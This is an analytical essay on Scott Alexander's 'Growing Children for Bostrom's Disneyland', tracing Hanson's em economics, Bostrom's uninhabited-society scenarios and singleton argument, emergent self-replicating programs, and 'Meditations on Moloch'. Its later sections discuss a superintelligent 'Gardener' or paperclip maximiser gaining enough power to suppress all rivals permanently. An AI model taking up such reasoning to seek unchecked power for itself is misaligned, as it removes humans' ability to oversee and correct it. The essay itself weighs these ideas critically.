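# Scott Alexander's "Growing Children for Bostrom's Disneyland" and the competitive erosion of value

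## Copied minds, competition and Bostrom's empty society, 1994 to 2014

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the short essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 13 July 2014. He imagines a future in which digital minds compete so hard that they shed everything unproductive, perhaps including consciousness, and asks whether new conscious beings could arise from patterns in the lifeless economy that remains. Alexander took this future from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had circulated a first draft of the idea in 2001. The economics behind it date back to a 1994 magazine article by Robin Hanson, then an artificial intelligence researcher and later an economist.

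### What copying does to wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) speculated that designing a mind from scratch might prove so hard that people would learn to copy one first. Copying requires a good enough model of each small part of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, to work out the part's next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. It also requires a scan of how the parts of one person's brain connect. Run on a computer, the whole model should then respond as that person would, even if nobody understands how a brain thinks. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. He called such a mind an upload, and later an "em", short for emulation. He granted that some people would doubt whether an em feels anything, and replied only that it would have to act as if it did.

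An em can duplicate itself, skills included, for the price of the hardware. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy's life would be worth living, which for her means that a lawyer's wage would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even when the copy must start life in debt for its computer. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, and copying continues until the wage is down to about her minimum. Only a few ems need to reason this way for the wage to settle near the lowest that any capable em will accept, and a large share of all lawyers are then copies of that em.

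Wages could stop falling if ems refused to make copies that would live badly, or if income reached the minimum an em needs to pay for its own running. Hanson did not expect refusal to hold for long, because ems who accept low wages would multiply, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out people with extreme and pliable values, who would make the best borrowers. Over many rounds of copying, he expected selection to favour whatever earns a line of copies the highest long-run return, and to remove "frills" that do not pay for themselves. He did not predict the greatest possible poverty, because reckless copiers would lose out too. He also thought that total wealth would rise, and that people with varied portfolios could stop working and still grow richer.

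Economists call competition of this kind Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until each member has only what it needs to survive. Incomes rose along with population over the last two centuries, apparently contradicting him. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) attributed this to a temporary mismatch. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible (few men donate to sperm banks as often as they could), and human children take many years to raise. Copying minds would remove the delay immediately, while selection would gradually favor those more willing to multiply. Bostrom estimated that an em population could double in "days or less".

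Settling other planets would not help for long. If a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, the volume of its territory grows with the cube of time, while the number of copies grows exponentially. Between year 100 and year 1,000 of the expansion, the volume grows a thousandfold. A population that doubles daily grows by about that much in ten days. Bostrom concluded that a government would quickly go bankrupt if it guaranteed every em a minimum income and let ems copy freely, however fast its economy grew.

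### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Hanson ended his projection at the point where engineers learn to take minds apart. He wrote that the future became particularly hard to project once people could merge copies or split off partial minds. Bostrom's first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins at that point.

In this scenario, ems have made many copies of themselves, and neuroscience has advanced until engineers can isolate a single faculty, such as arithmetic or language, and connect it to faculties taken from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. Ems then start paying for work they used to do themselves. They begin with arithmetic, which they can rent from a firm whenever they need to do their accounts. Later they do the same with eloquence, and eventually with personal decisions, which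 an executive module can make by scanning its client's goals and managing the client's assets. Some ems keep their faculties because they enjoy using them, much as people still knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

Bostrom noted that this could fail if a mathematics module had to fit the language module closely and both had to fit the executive. The efficient unit would then remain something like a whole human mind. He thought this was possible but that no one had grounds to be confident of it. Human minds may be the best design only for neurons, which cannot copy a faculty at will or send it to another head at high bandwidth. In a note, he pointed to the economics of the firm, starting with Ronald Coase's 1937 paper, which argued that companies do some work in-house because using the market has its own costs. Minds might stay whole for a similar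 reason, but Bostrom left that literature for another occasion.

The step from scattered modules to lost consciousness is weaker. Bostrom relied on a comparison with corporations and states, which are complex and capable but which most people assume have no experience beyond that of their members. A network of modules might be like that, or it might be conscious in some unfamiliar way. Bostrom did not explain which arrangements of parts have experiences, so he showed that the loss is conceivable but left its likelihood open. If it did happen, the result would be what he called an "uninhabited society", rich and inventive but without anyone whose welfare matters. He objected to the lack of consciousness in such a society, not to its being made of machines, since a conscious machine would count as much as a person.

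His other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", requires no assumption about modules. The workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to be useful. The fittest worker might spend its whole existence on repetitive labour that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

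One reply to both scenarios is that our ancestors also lived under competition, and it gave them dancing and jokes. Biologists explain much of this behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, a burden that only a healthy bird can carry. Play, or even consciousness, might survive as such a signal. Bostrom found this hard to rule out but gave several reasons to doubt it. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and ems reproduce without sex. Better ways of proving one's quality may also emerge. A lender already prefers a bank statement to a Rolex, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly, at far less expense to an honest client. Many signals that are hard to fake also have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and young men in gangs compete by fighting.

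### How small an advantage is enough

Bostrom called agents that keep consciousness and pursue activities worthwhile in themselves "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Being outcompeted can mean that these agents lose their resources and die out, or that they live on, perhaps with no fall in their numbers, while their share of population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counted even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. That verdict depends on how much weight one gives to lives that never come to exist. Someone who mainly wants worthwhile life to continue somewhere will find a shrinking share much easier to accept than extinction.

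An invented example shows how little it takes to produce either result. Let some type of agent have an advantage *s* in each generation, and let its odds be its number divided by the number of everyone else. Then:

odds after *n* generations = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ⁿ

Suppose that *s* is 1% and that one agent in a million is of this type at the start. The type makes up half the population once 1.01ⁿ reaches a million, which takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. That is almost 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but under four years with daily copying. After half that time the type is still only one agent in a thousand, so observers could easily miss the change. If the advantage is 0.1%, daily copying takes about 38 years to produce the same result.

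The calculation holds only if offspring inherit the trait, which copying makes easy, and if variants arise. Bostrom considered whether a careful society could prevent variants. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but an agent could still turn into a ruthless competitor by learning something or by joining two modules that behave unexpectedly together. Prevention also wouldn't help if such agents existed from the start, and Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive now would gladly multiply, outsource and give up leisure if they could. A society that blocked every new variant would have to ban experiment and growth, and he did not want that either.

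The remaining condition is that keeping the value puts a worker at a competitive disadvantage. If music has no effect on a worker's competitiveness, *s* is zero and selection doesn't change how common music is, but if musical workers do better work, selection spreads music. The pessimistic story therefore depends on whether consciousness, play and affection put workers at a disadvantage, which no formula can settle. The example also treats *s* as fixed, although laws and taxes can change it.

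### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom proposed changing what selection rewards. A ban on outsourcing would lose a lot of useful production, so he preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, at rates high enough to keep those minds thriving. The unconscious competitors could remain, and property-owning robots without feelings could even leave eudaemonic agents better off if they added enough to total resources.

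Bostrom doubted that the market would preserve conscious life just because people who value it can pay for it themselves. More productive agents might rob the others, by force or by lobbying for favourable laws, and they would reach unclaimed regions of space first. Tastes might also drift over the generations. And the survival of worthwhile life into the far future is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each can see that a single contribution hardly matters and so spends the money on something else.

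A single country could not control this evolution either. A state that taxed its outsourcers would produce less than a neighbour that did not, and selection would start again among states. A government that foresaw this might drop its policy well before it lost anything. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a world government, democratic or not, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement.

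Because the definition is so wide, "only" makes a weaker claim than it seems to. Bostrom described a war over resources in which agents can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and some eudaemonic agents strike a good bargain with the winning side and are safe from then on. He then observed that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. An alternative proposed in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a January 2015 post from an online reading group, also led back to a singleton. One participant suggested that each family of copies should hold a fixed share of votes and support its own members, so that reckless copying would impoverish only the copiers. Another objected that families which spent everything on competing would attack the rest, and that any power strong enough to stop them would again be a singleton.

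Bostrom did not recommend building a singleton straight away, since it might turn into a permanent global tyranny. He also did not forecast the empty future, and wrote that the paper "will not claim that this is what will happen". He was arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution can be trusted to lead to better things, so he only needed to show that an empty future was possible.

### From the 2004 paper to page 173

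The outsourcing scenario had some readers before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public in 2014. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, cited it as a case in which people hand all their thinking to non-conscious programs. The eleventh chapter of Bostrom's book covers multipolar scenarios, which *Superintelligence 17*, an earlier post from the reading group, described as futures in which no single agent takes over the world. Bostrom carried over long passages from the 2004 paper, some almost word for word. In the book, the ems rent their arithmetic from Gauss-Modules, Inc. and their conversation from a firm named after Coleridge.

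Bostrom also made the conditions more explicit in 2014. The hobbyists who kept their own faculties, who simply lost in his 2004 account, now lose if resources flow, on balance, from less efficient agents to more efficient ones. Property might slow that flow. Bostrom imagined clans that begin with different amounts of capital and choose their own policies on reproduction. A clan that multiplies without limit ends in poverty. One that grows more slowly than its capital gets richer per head, provided nobody steals its wealth or redistributes it to the clans that multiplied. Cheap copying alone therefore doesn't have to make everyone poor, though a prudent clan may still own a shrinking share of total wealth.

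The chapter is equally cautious about happiness. In a passage that the website Qualia Computing reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom pointed out that owners could adjust an em's mood directly, through the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. What matters is therefore which mood gets the most work done, not how a human would feel in the em's place. If that mood is joyful eagerness, the em economy could be close to paradise. If it is an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, the ems might wish they had never existed. Bostrom claimed only that "we do not know that it is not so" about the gloomier answer.

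Bostrom next turned to consciousness. He now thought its absence most salient for artificial intelligence, whose structure might differ greatly from a human mind's, but he kept the earlier scenario in which ems modify themselves until little of the human design remains. On page 173 he repeated his 2004 description of an uninhabited society in nearly the same sentences, but gave it a new ending. He described a place of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", and called it "A Disneyland without children." Alexander, who was still reading the book when he wrote his essay, quoted the phrase as "a Disneyland with no children". His wording has sometimes replaced the original, as in *Takeoff & Takeover*, where Raemon (2022) used it as an epigraph under Bostrom's name.

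## What the essay of July 2014 argues

Alexander opened the essay on Slate Star Codex by warning that he had started with something to say but had digressed into "total crackpottery". He wrote that everything after the halfway mark should have been a science fiction story, but he was too lazy to change it. He thought a singleton was more likely than the competitive future he was about to describe, but he wrote about that future because many possible paths seemed to him to lead there. If our path does, he expected us to be "pretty doomed", and he offered only a "very faint glimmer of hope".

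### Agents with nothing left to choose

Alexander starts from the claim that brutal Malthusian competition, combined with the power to edit one's own mind and other minds, necessarily removes everything that is not directly and maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. He read Bostrom as adding consciousness to the list, though Bostrom had claimed only that such losses were possible. The power to edit matters because ordinary selection can favor a better variant only after one appears, while an agent that can edit itself can delete its love of music as soon as that love makes it lose a contract.

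Alexander then listed several assertions without defending them and invited readers to challenge them in the comments. Agents compete for limited resources and ultimately for survival, perhaps on time scales below a microsecond. Nanomachines, or the nearest thing that physics allows, do much of the work. Each agent calculates explicitly which action will earn it the most, and it either takes that action or loses to an agent that does. A head start gives an agent some freedom, but only until the agent uses it up or others copy or steal it. During the first million years an agent might occasionally give up income on principle, but selection removes such agents, and after that there are no exceptions. Free will becomes a formality, because an agent may choose any action but dies at once unless it chooses the most profitable one. Technological progress eventually stops at physical limits.

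Much of the conclusion is already in the list. One reader pointed out that a less productive agent can live indefinitely on a small holding if nobody can take the holding away. Alexander excludes that case with his assertion about head starts, but he does not show why property rights must fail. Another reader objected that no agent could know its best action while clever rivals were feeding it false information. Alexander replied that agents needed only to maximise their expected earnings, which is a fair answer but weakens the image of option C. In many contests, such as a penalty kick in football, the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Perfect competitors might therefore make many random choices, although the total of those choices can still be very regular.

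### An economy that looks like physics

Alexander needed that regularity for his next step. He pictured the agents as tiny, extremely fast and almost wholly reflexive, like the "grey goo" of science fiction, self-copying nanomachines that turn everything they reach into more of themselves. He then imagined someone sealing a one-metre sphere of this economy in an unbreakable container and bringing it to Earth. Scientists would measure the sphere's overall behaviour and write down some laws, much as they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature. They would not try to model each agent's calculations, and might not even realise that there were agents.

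He borrowed a name for this, "Artificial Nature", from Karl Schroeder's series of novels about Virga, a vast bubble where people live with simple technology. *Rich Horton Reviews Ashes of Candesce* describes Artificial Nature as essentially a purely virtual existence, which the novels oppose to intelligence that has a body. Alexander mainly took the idea of technology so pervasive that it replaces the natural world. Nautilus' *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* raises the related possibility that alien life has advanced until it looks like physics.

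Alexander used microbes to show how both descriptions can fit the same thing. Bread left outside grows greenish-white spots. If someone puts these on the white spots that grow on a plate of agar, some of the white spots die, but this stops working if repeated too often. An observer could record all this as a set of natural laws, or use a microscope and find organisms at war. The goo would have its own equivalents of species, because different kinds of work would succeed in empty space, on asteroids and around stars. Alexander thought that an economy of asteroid factories and cargo ships would serve as well as goo, though its patterns would be harder to compare with physics.

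Creatures could evolve on top of the economy only if its "laws" stayed the same for long enough. They might not, because economic agents can adapt, as the microbes do when the survivors of the treatment are resistant to it. Electrons do not adapt in this way. Alexander partly addressed this problem by assuming that technology would reach its limits first, so that the agents had no improvements left to make. But strategies can keep changing without new technology when each one beats another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. He allowed for cyclic changes, which would do no harm if they were slow or regular.

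### Where consciousness could come back

If competition strips the agents bare, Alexander reasoned, consciousness and freedom from Malthusian pressure can return only in structures larger than the agents.

One such structure is the economy as a whole. An ant colony seems more like an organism than any ant in it does. Similarly, an economy around a star might sense threats, act on them and debate large policies. Alexander expected it to resemble a brain more than a government. If the agents controlled this central planner in detail, they would presumably strip it down too. If it resulted from a series of compromises that no agent could improve on, it might have "some wiggle room".

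Alexander was more interested in higher-level patterns, which form from the behaviour of many agents without any of them intending it. Business cycles are an example in present-day economies. His future economy might produce whorls, eddies or snowflakes of activity, and perhaps a replicator, a structure that causes copies of itself to be made. Replicators could go through evolution again, with mutation, sex, many-celled bodies and "eventually, maybe, sapience". The results would include a *Mus economicus*, an economic mouse, as well as a new *Homo economicus*. These creatures might study the goo as we study matter, and never learn that it was once an economy.

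Alexander stressed that no agent would give up anything for the pattern's sake, because the pattern would consist entirely of actions that were already the most productive ones available. This requirement is strict, since a pattern survives only if no agent in it could do better by acting differently. If a pattern needed a thousand agents to hold a shipment slightly longer than was best for them, each would gain by selling early, and the pattern would collapse.

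A traffic jam is an example of a pattern that satisfies the requirement for a while. It can travel backwards along a motorway while every car moves forwards, and no driver can escape it by refusing to brake. But it wastes everyone's time, so drivers who could coordinate would get rid of it. Agents as capable as Alexander's might well coordinate, which would leave only patterns that are harmless or useful to them. A replicator must also spread, by changing nearby prices or stocks so that neighbouring agents, still doing whatever pays best, start to behave in the same way.

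One reader asked why self-copying patterns do not already appear in economic data, and suggested that an intelligently optimised economy would be especially unlikely to contain them. Alexander answered that "very degenerate" ones do appear, such as feedback loops between trading programs that occasionally shut down a market. He hoped that a vastly more complex economy would produce better ones. The example is weak support, because exchanges and trading firms lose money in such episodes and try to prevent them.

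Another reader asked why intelligence would lose at the lower level but win at the higher one. Alexander replied that the goo would still be intelligent in a narrow way, and that a superintelligence had already optimised it and so made itself obsolete. The new creatures would have had no designer like that. His answer implies that consciousness is useful to creatures that are still evolving but useless to a finished economy. This is coherent, but he gave no independent reason to believe it.

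### Replicators that nobody designed

Alexander's example of a replicator came from the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game runs on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off at every step depending on how many of its eight neighbours were on. Alexander wrote that one can "convince" the game to make a replicator, an apt verb because enthusiasts engineered the known replicators with great care. These replicators show that simple rules permit self-copying, but not that it would start by itself, which his hope requires.

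*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also distinguishes hand-built replicators from those that emerge from a system's own dynamics. Thomas Ray wrote a replicator of the first kind for Tierra, a simulated computer in which its copies mutated and some became parasites. The best evidence for the second kind came ten years after Alexander's essay. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer picked programs in random pairs, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and cut it in two again. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner. No score rewarded copying or any other behavior.

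In about 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. A takeover occurred in only three of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 epochs, so lucky starting strings do not explain the result. Even when the researchers planted a working replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. About half of the long runs still ended in a takeover with mutation switched off and a fixed sequence of pairings, so random mutation was not essential either. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

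Two members of that team helped revise this conclusion in 2026. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that tests whether a program copies itself, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average, while drawing strings completely at random took 29 million. But random drawing took only 450,000 when half of the bytes were instructions, and 94,000 when those instructions included one more useful byte value. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, but it lets one spread, which random drawing cannot do.

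How soon a replicator appears also depends heavily on the rules. In a version of the programming language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators take over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes. None arose by itself in billions of executions, even in a variant where a replicator can be as short as 25 bytes. Replicators planted in either version often spread quickly, so the obstacle was getting the first one to arise. Nobody knows how complicated the simplest replicator in Alexander's economy would have to be.

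The soup also differs from Alexander's economy because its random programs do not defend themselves. A replicator can freely take over its neighbours' space, whereas every part of the economy already belongs to an agent that would resist any loss. The replicators in the soup are also the basic units of their world, so they correspond to the self-copying agents with which the economy begins. Alexander needed a second generation of replicators, made of the behaviour of the first, and neither study demonstrated one. The experiments make his hope less fanciful than it was in 2014, because they show that self-copying can begin without a designer, but they do not test whether that second generation can arise, which is the hardest step.

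### Whether an economy could have experiences

The closest argument for the other route, in which the economy is a single mind, comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. One of Alexander's readers linked to it under the essay. Schwitzgebel's draft of *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), dated eight days after the essay, starts from materialism, the view that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved like us would be too.

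He then imagined aliens shaped like woolly mammoths, whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. They trade, marry and enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect understands him. If these "antheads" are conscious, a mind can consist of separate creatures. Schwitzgebel argued that the United States meets the usual materialist criteria at least as well as a rabbit does, because the country pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself and reports on its own condition. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Multiplying 300 million Americans by the 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye, and counting only one three-hundredth of that stimulation as communication between people, also gives about 10¹⁴.

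Schwitzgebel did not insist on the conclusion, and allowed that he might instead have challenged materialists to find better criteria or given people a reason to distrust grand theories of mind. In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), he reported that he had emailed prominent materialists about the idea and that about half of those who replied did not rule it out.

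The objection in that title is that a nation may owe its abilities mostly to its citizens' cleverness, and only slightly to the relations between them. Schwitzgebel answered that much human thinking also happens inside specialised parts of the brain, which then share their results. In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, François Kammerer tried to improve on Chalmers's suggestion by proposing that a whole lacks a conscious state if having that state would depend on some of its parts consciously thinking about the whole. Americans think about America, and the country could not act as it does if they stopped. The insects never think about the anthead, so Kammerer's proposal allows it to be conscious.

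In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replied with the case of Leo, who processes video of an ocean trench for a conscious group without knowing that the group exists. When he learns of it, he becomes depressed and keeps working only because he feels he owes it to the group. On one reading of Kammerer's principle, the group would then stop seeing the trench, although its processing had not changed. Schwitzgebel also noted that the principle permits other group minds.

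It permits Alexander's economy, whose agents are assumed not to be conscious and so cannot consciously think about the whole. Chalmers's objection is also weaker against a mass of simple reflexive agents than against a nation of people, though it could still apply to a planner whose intelligence came from a few brilliant components.

The same reasoning weakens the fear that prompted the essay. If Schwitzgebel is right, the corporations and states to which Bostrom compared his unconscious society may have experiences, and an economy that processes information and protects itself might never lack consciousness. Someone who uses Schwitzgebel's criteria to argue that consciousness would return therefore has less reason to think it would disappear in the first place. But a conscious economy could still be as joyless as Bostrom's overworked labourers.

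### How much hope is left

Alexander guessed that the new creatures would live much as we do, because they too would have evolved. But they would inherit nothing from us. Human affection owes much to the long work of raising helpless children, and a pattern that reproduced by splitting in two wouldn't have to do that work. The hope is therefore that new minds will replace ours, which offers something to a person who wants happy minds of some kind to exist, but almost nothing to someone who wants human love, music and friendship to continue.

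Alexander also imagined that the creatures might repeat our mistake, falling into their own Malthusian trap or building a machine that makes only paperclips. After several such levels, some creatures might finally create a benevolent singleton. He doubted that they would rescue anyone below them, since to them the lower levels would simply be physics, and a rescue would be like a human scientist trying to free electrons from orbiting nuclei.

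Alexander gave no probabilities, but a simple model shows what the idea of repeated levels can add. Let *p* be the chance that a level achieves a good outcome, and *q* the chance that a failed level produces a successor. If the odds are the same at every level, the chance *P* that some level succeeds is:

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qP*, and therefore *P* = *p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* at 0.1, the results are as follows.

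| Chance that a failed level has a successor (*q*) | Chance that some level succeeds (*P*) | Chance remaining once the first level has failed (*qP*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters most for Alexander's question, because he asked what hope remains after our level has failed. If successors are certain, some level will eventually succeed as long as *p* is above zero. If successors are rare, the repeated levels add almost nothing to the chance of success. The soup experiments are not enough to estimate *q*, because *q* covers the whole path from an optimised economy to new intelligent beings. Alexander also thought such patterns were much less likely to arise under a paperclip maker than in a competitive economy, so *q* depends on how a level fails.

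Assuming constant odds probably overstates *P*. One of Alexander's readers observed that each level would have less room than the one below it and would run more slowly. If *q* starts at 0.5 and halves at every level, *P* falls from 0.18 to about 0.16. A failure is also evidence that success is hard. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 at every level or zero at every level, so it still averages 0.1. With *q* fixed at 0.5, the chance remaining after the first failure is about 7%, compared with 9% in the table.

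## From the essay to "Meditations on Moloch" and the dispute with Hanson, 2014 to 2016

Seventeen days after his essay on Bostrom's Disneyland, Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a far longer essay that used the same mechanism to explain why so much goes wrong in ordinary life. Its title comes from an Allen Ginsberg poem in which Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for civilisation. One version of the post opens with what Alexander had been reading that month, including the poem, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay by the philosopher Nick Land. Alexander wanted to explain how a system can survive when everyone in it hates it. He argued that this can happen without anyone wanting it, because each person may be responding sensibly to everyone else.

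### From island rats to arms races

Alexander called such a situation a multipolar trap. In his clearest example, a few rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They have a dozen children each, and within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed. From then on some rats in every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. A sect that limits itself to two children per couple disappears in the same way, and so does a sect that leaves some nuts uneaten to make the stores last.

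A competitor can gain an advantage by sacrificing something it values, and its rivals must then do the same or lose. Once all of them have done it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but the value is gone. Alexander applied this general rule to sweatshops, military spending, cancer cells and families who take a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools.

The new argument assumes less than the July essay, which relied on agents that can edit minds, because the rats need only ordinary inheritance. But it also groups together two processes that need different solutions. Governments in an arms race can look ahead, and if they all prefer peace, a treaty with inspections may be enough. A promise among rats fails once a few rats ignore it and have more children. The copied minds of the far future could be in either position, depending on whether they can bind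 their own copies. Most of Alexander's everyday cases resemble the arms race, so they are weaker evidence about that future than a reader might assume from how many there are.

### Why the rats' fate has not yet been ours

People still make art, so something must be limiting these traps. Alexander named four restraints and argued that new technology tends to weaken all of them.

One is a surplus of resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it live in plenty until they have multiplied enough to eat it all. Alexander thought that humanity was in a similar period, which Hanson calls the "dream time", and that it would end once minds could be copied easily.

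Physical limits also protect workers. A slave owner who withheld food and sleep would get less work. Alexander cited the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient masters often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom because this was more profitable than whipping them. Drugs that replace sleep or dull distress would remove some of that protection, and a robot that needs neither food nor sleep would remove the rest.

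Slow reproduction is another physical limit. Alexander's example is Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they had eight children per couple and everyone else had two, they could grow from 2% of the population to half of it in three generations. Those assumptions actually give 57%, but the supporters' own article admitted that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, Quiverfull's share would instead fall to about 0.9%. A movement that could copy its adult believers instead of raising children would lose far fewer members.

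The third restraint is that many competitions reward serving people. However badly an Ethiopian coffee plantation needs to cut costs, it must still sell coffee that Americans want and offer jobs that Ethiopians will accept. This protection fails when a business can profit by acting against people's wishes. The plantation might use a pesticide that harms its customers without their knowledge, or cut wages when five people apply for every job. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs to attract workers. People without wages also stop being customers, unless they own property. Alexander mentioned owners only briefly, as a few capitalists who might benefit, although the outcome depends heavily on how many people own the robots.

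That leaves coordination, which for Alexander meant agreements plus some means of enforcing them. Governments provide both, and so do students who shun cheats. *Meditations on Moloch* gives the example of a thousand fish farms sharing a lake, where each could pay $300 a month for a filter that saves every farm $1. With no filters, pollution wipes out each farm's monthly profit of $1,000. If all of them install filters, each makes $700, but any single farm earns more by switching its own filter off.

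*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this outlook too pessimistic and suggests that assuming people are 95% selfish instead of 100% would help. That isn't enough by itself in the fish farm example. A farmer who values each neighbour's dollar at five cents counts the benefit of a filter as about $51, far below its cost. To justify buying one, the farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. A little goodwill may still help a lot if it persuades the farmers to set up inspections, since each could gain up to $700 a month. It would not save the rats, because selection would remove their goodwill along with their art.

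Alexander granted that technology can make coordination easier, such as by helping people to organise online. But he was more afraid of markets so anonymous that no government could close them, and of a superintelligence with more than half of all the power in the world, which nobody could force to keep an agreement. These fears are the least convincing part of his case against the restraints, because better technology may also make promises easier to check. The auditor in Bostrom's 2004 paper, who inspects a mind directly, could confirm that an em intends to keep its word. Alexander gave no reason to expect ways of evading agreements to improve faster than ways of enforcing them.

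### A Gardener for the universe

Alexander expected one of two endings if nothing stopped the process. A superintelligence might turn everything into some arbitrary product, such as paperclips, or ems might compete until they had edited away even the wish for art and love. For the second ending, he again quoted Bostrom's description of an uninhabited society, and he made consciousness the last thing lost to competition. He also returned to an idea from his July essay on Slate Star Codex, where he had wondered whether the agents would compete for a currency based on mass and energy. This time he described a "fundamental-level mass-energy economy" taking the Earth apart for its atoms.

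Alexander dropped the July essay's hope that new conscious beings might arise in the lifeless economy, without explaining why. He also ruled out the smaller hope that humanity might keep a tiny preserve while the rest of the universe went to other uses. He argued that competitors cannot agree to that, any more than rats filling an island would set aside a corner for artists.

The singleton, which Alexander had mentioned only in an aside in the earlier essay, was now his remedy. He wanted a "Gardener" with human values and power over the whole universe, because he thought any smaller refuge would fail. A country that banned dangerous research would still face foreign armies, diseases and businesses. It could lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more on its defences. Alexander thought a Gardener was achievable because a machine that can improve its own design might become so much more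 powerful than its rivals that it could suppress them all permanently. Bostrom's singleton could also be an alliance or a shared moral code. Alexander's version is narrower and would be harder to reverse if it went wrong.

His argument relies on a comparison with monarchy. He wrote that an absolute monarch has "permanently won all competitions" and can therefore change everyone else's incentives without having any of his own. Real monarchs have not won permanently, because they depend on generals, officials and tax collectors and must keep enough of them content to avoid a coup. A dictator may have fewer people to please than an elected leader, and may please them at everyone else's expense.

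A machine could escape this objection if it did its own policing and needed no supporters. But it would still have to stay unified across distances that signals take years to cross, and its distant parts might start pursuing their own growth. Alexander's example of cancer illustrates the danger, since a body is a kind of garden and its cells sometimes escape control. The people building the machine would also be competing with one another while deciding what it should value.

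Alexander did not pretend that central power is safe. He described a choice between tyranny and failure to coordinate, with Stalin at one end and every multipolar trap at the other, and called it "a really hard problem". He reduced the risk by stipulating that the Gardener shares human values, which leaves open how anyone would make sure of that. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let a good Gardener be worth 1 and an empty universe 0. Let *g* be the chance that the Gardener turns out well, *t* the value of its rule if it does not, and *c* the value of what competition would leave without it. Building it is then the better bet if:

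*g* > (*c* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

If competition leaves nothing of value and a bad Gardener is no worse than that, any chance of success is enough to justify trying to install one. If a bad Gardener would be as terrible as a good one would be wonderful (*t* = −1), the chance of success must exceed 50%. If competition would also leave a world half as good as the Gardener's, the threshold rises to 75%. Alexander's case for a Gardener therefore depends on his pessimism about competition, and two years later he was less sure of it.

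### The company that no longer needs people

In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of the em economy he had sketched in 1994. Alexander praised it at length in *Book Review* (2016), although he thought engineers would probably build artificial intelligence before they could copy a brain. Hanson still expected copying to push wages down to the cost of running an em, while humans with investments grew very rich. He thought ems would mostly be content, because employers would copy people who enjoy hard work. Alexander acknowledged that this future is hard to fault if only happiness counts. He replied that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are still his, and he wanted to defend them.

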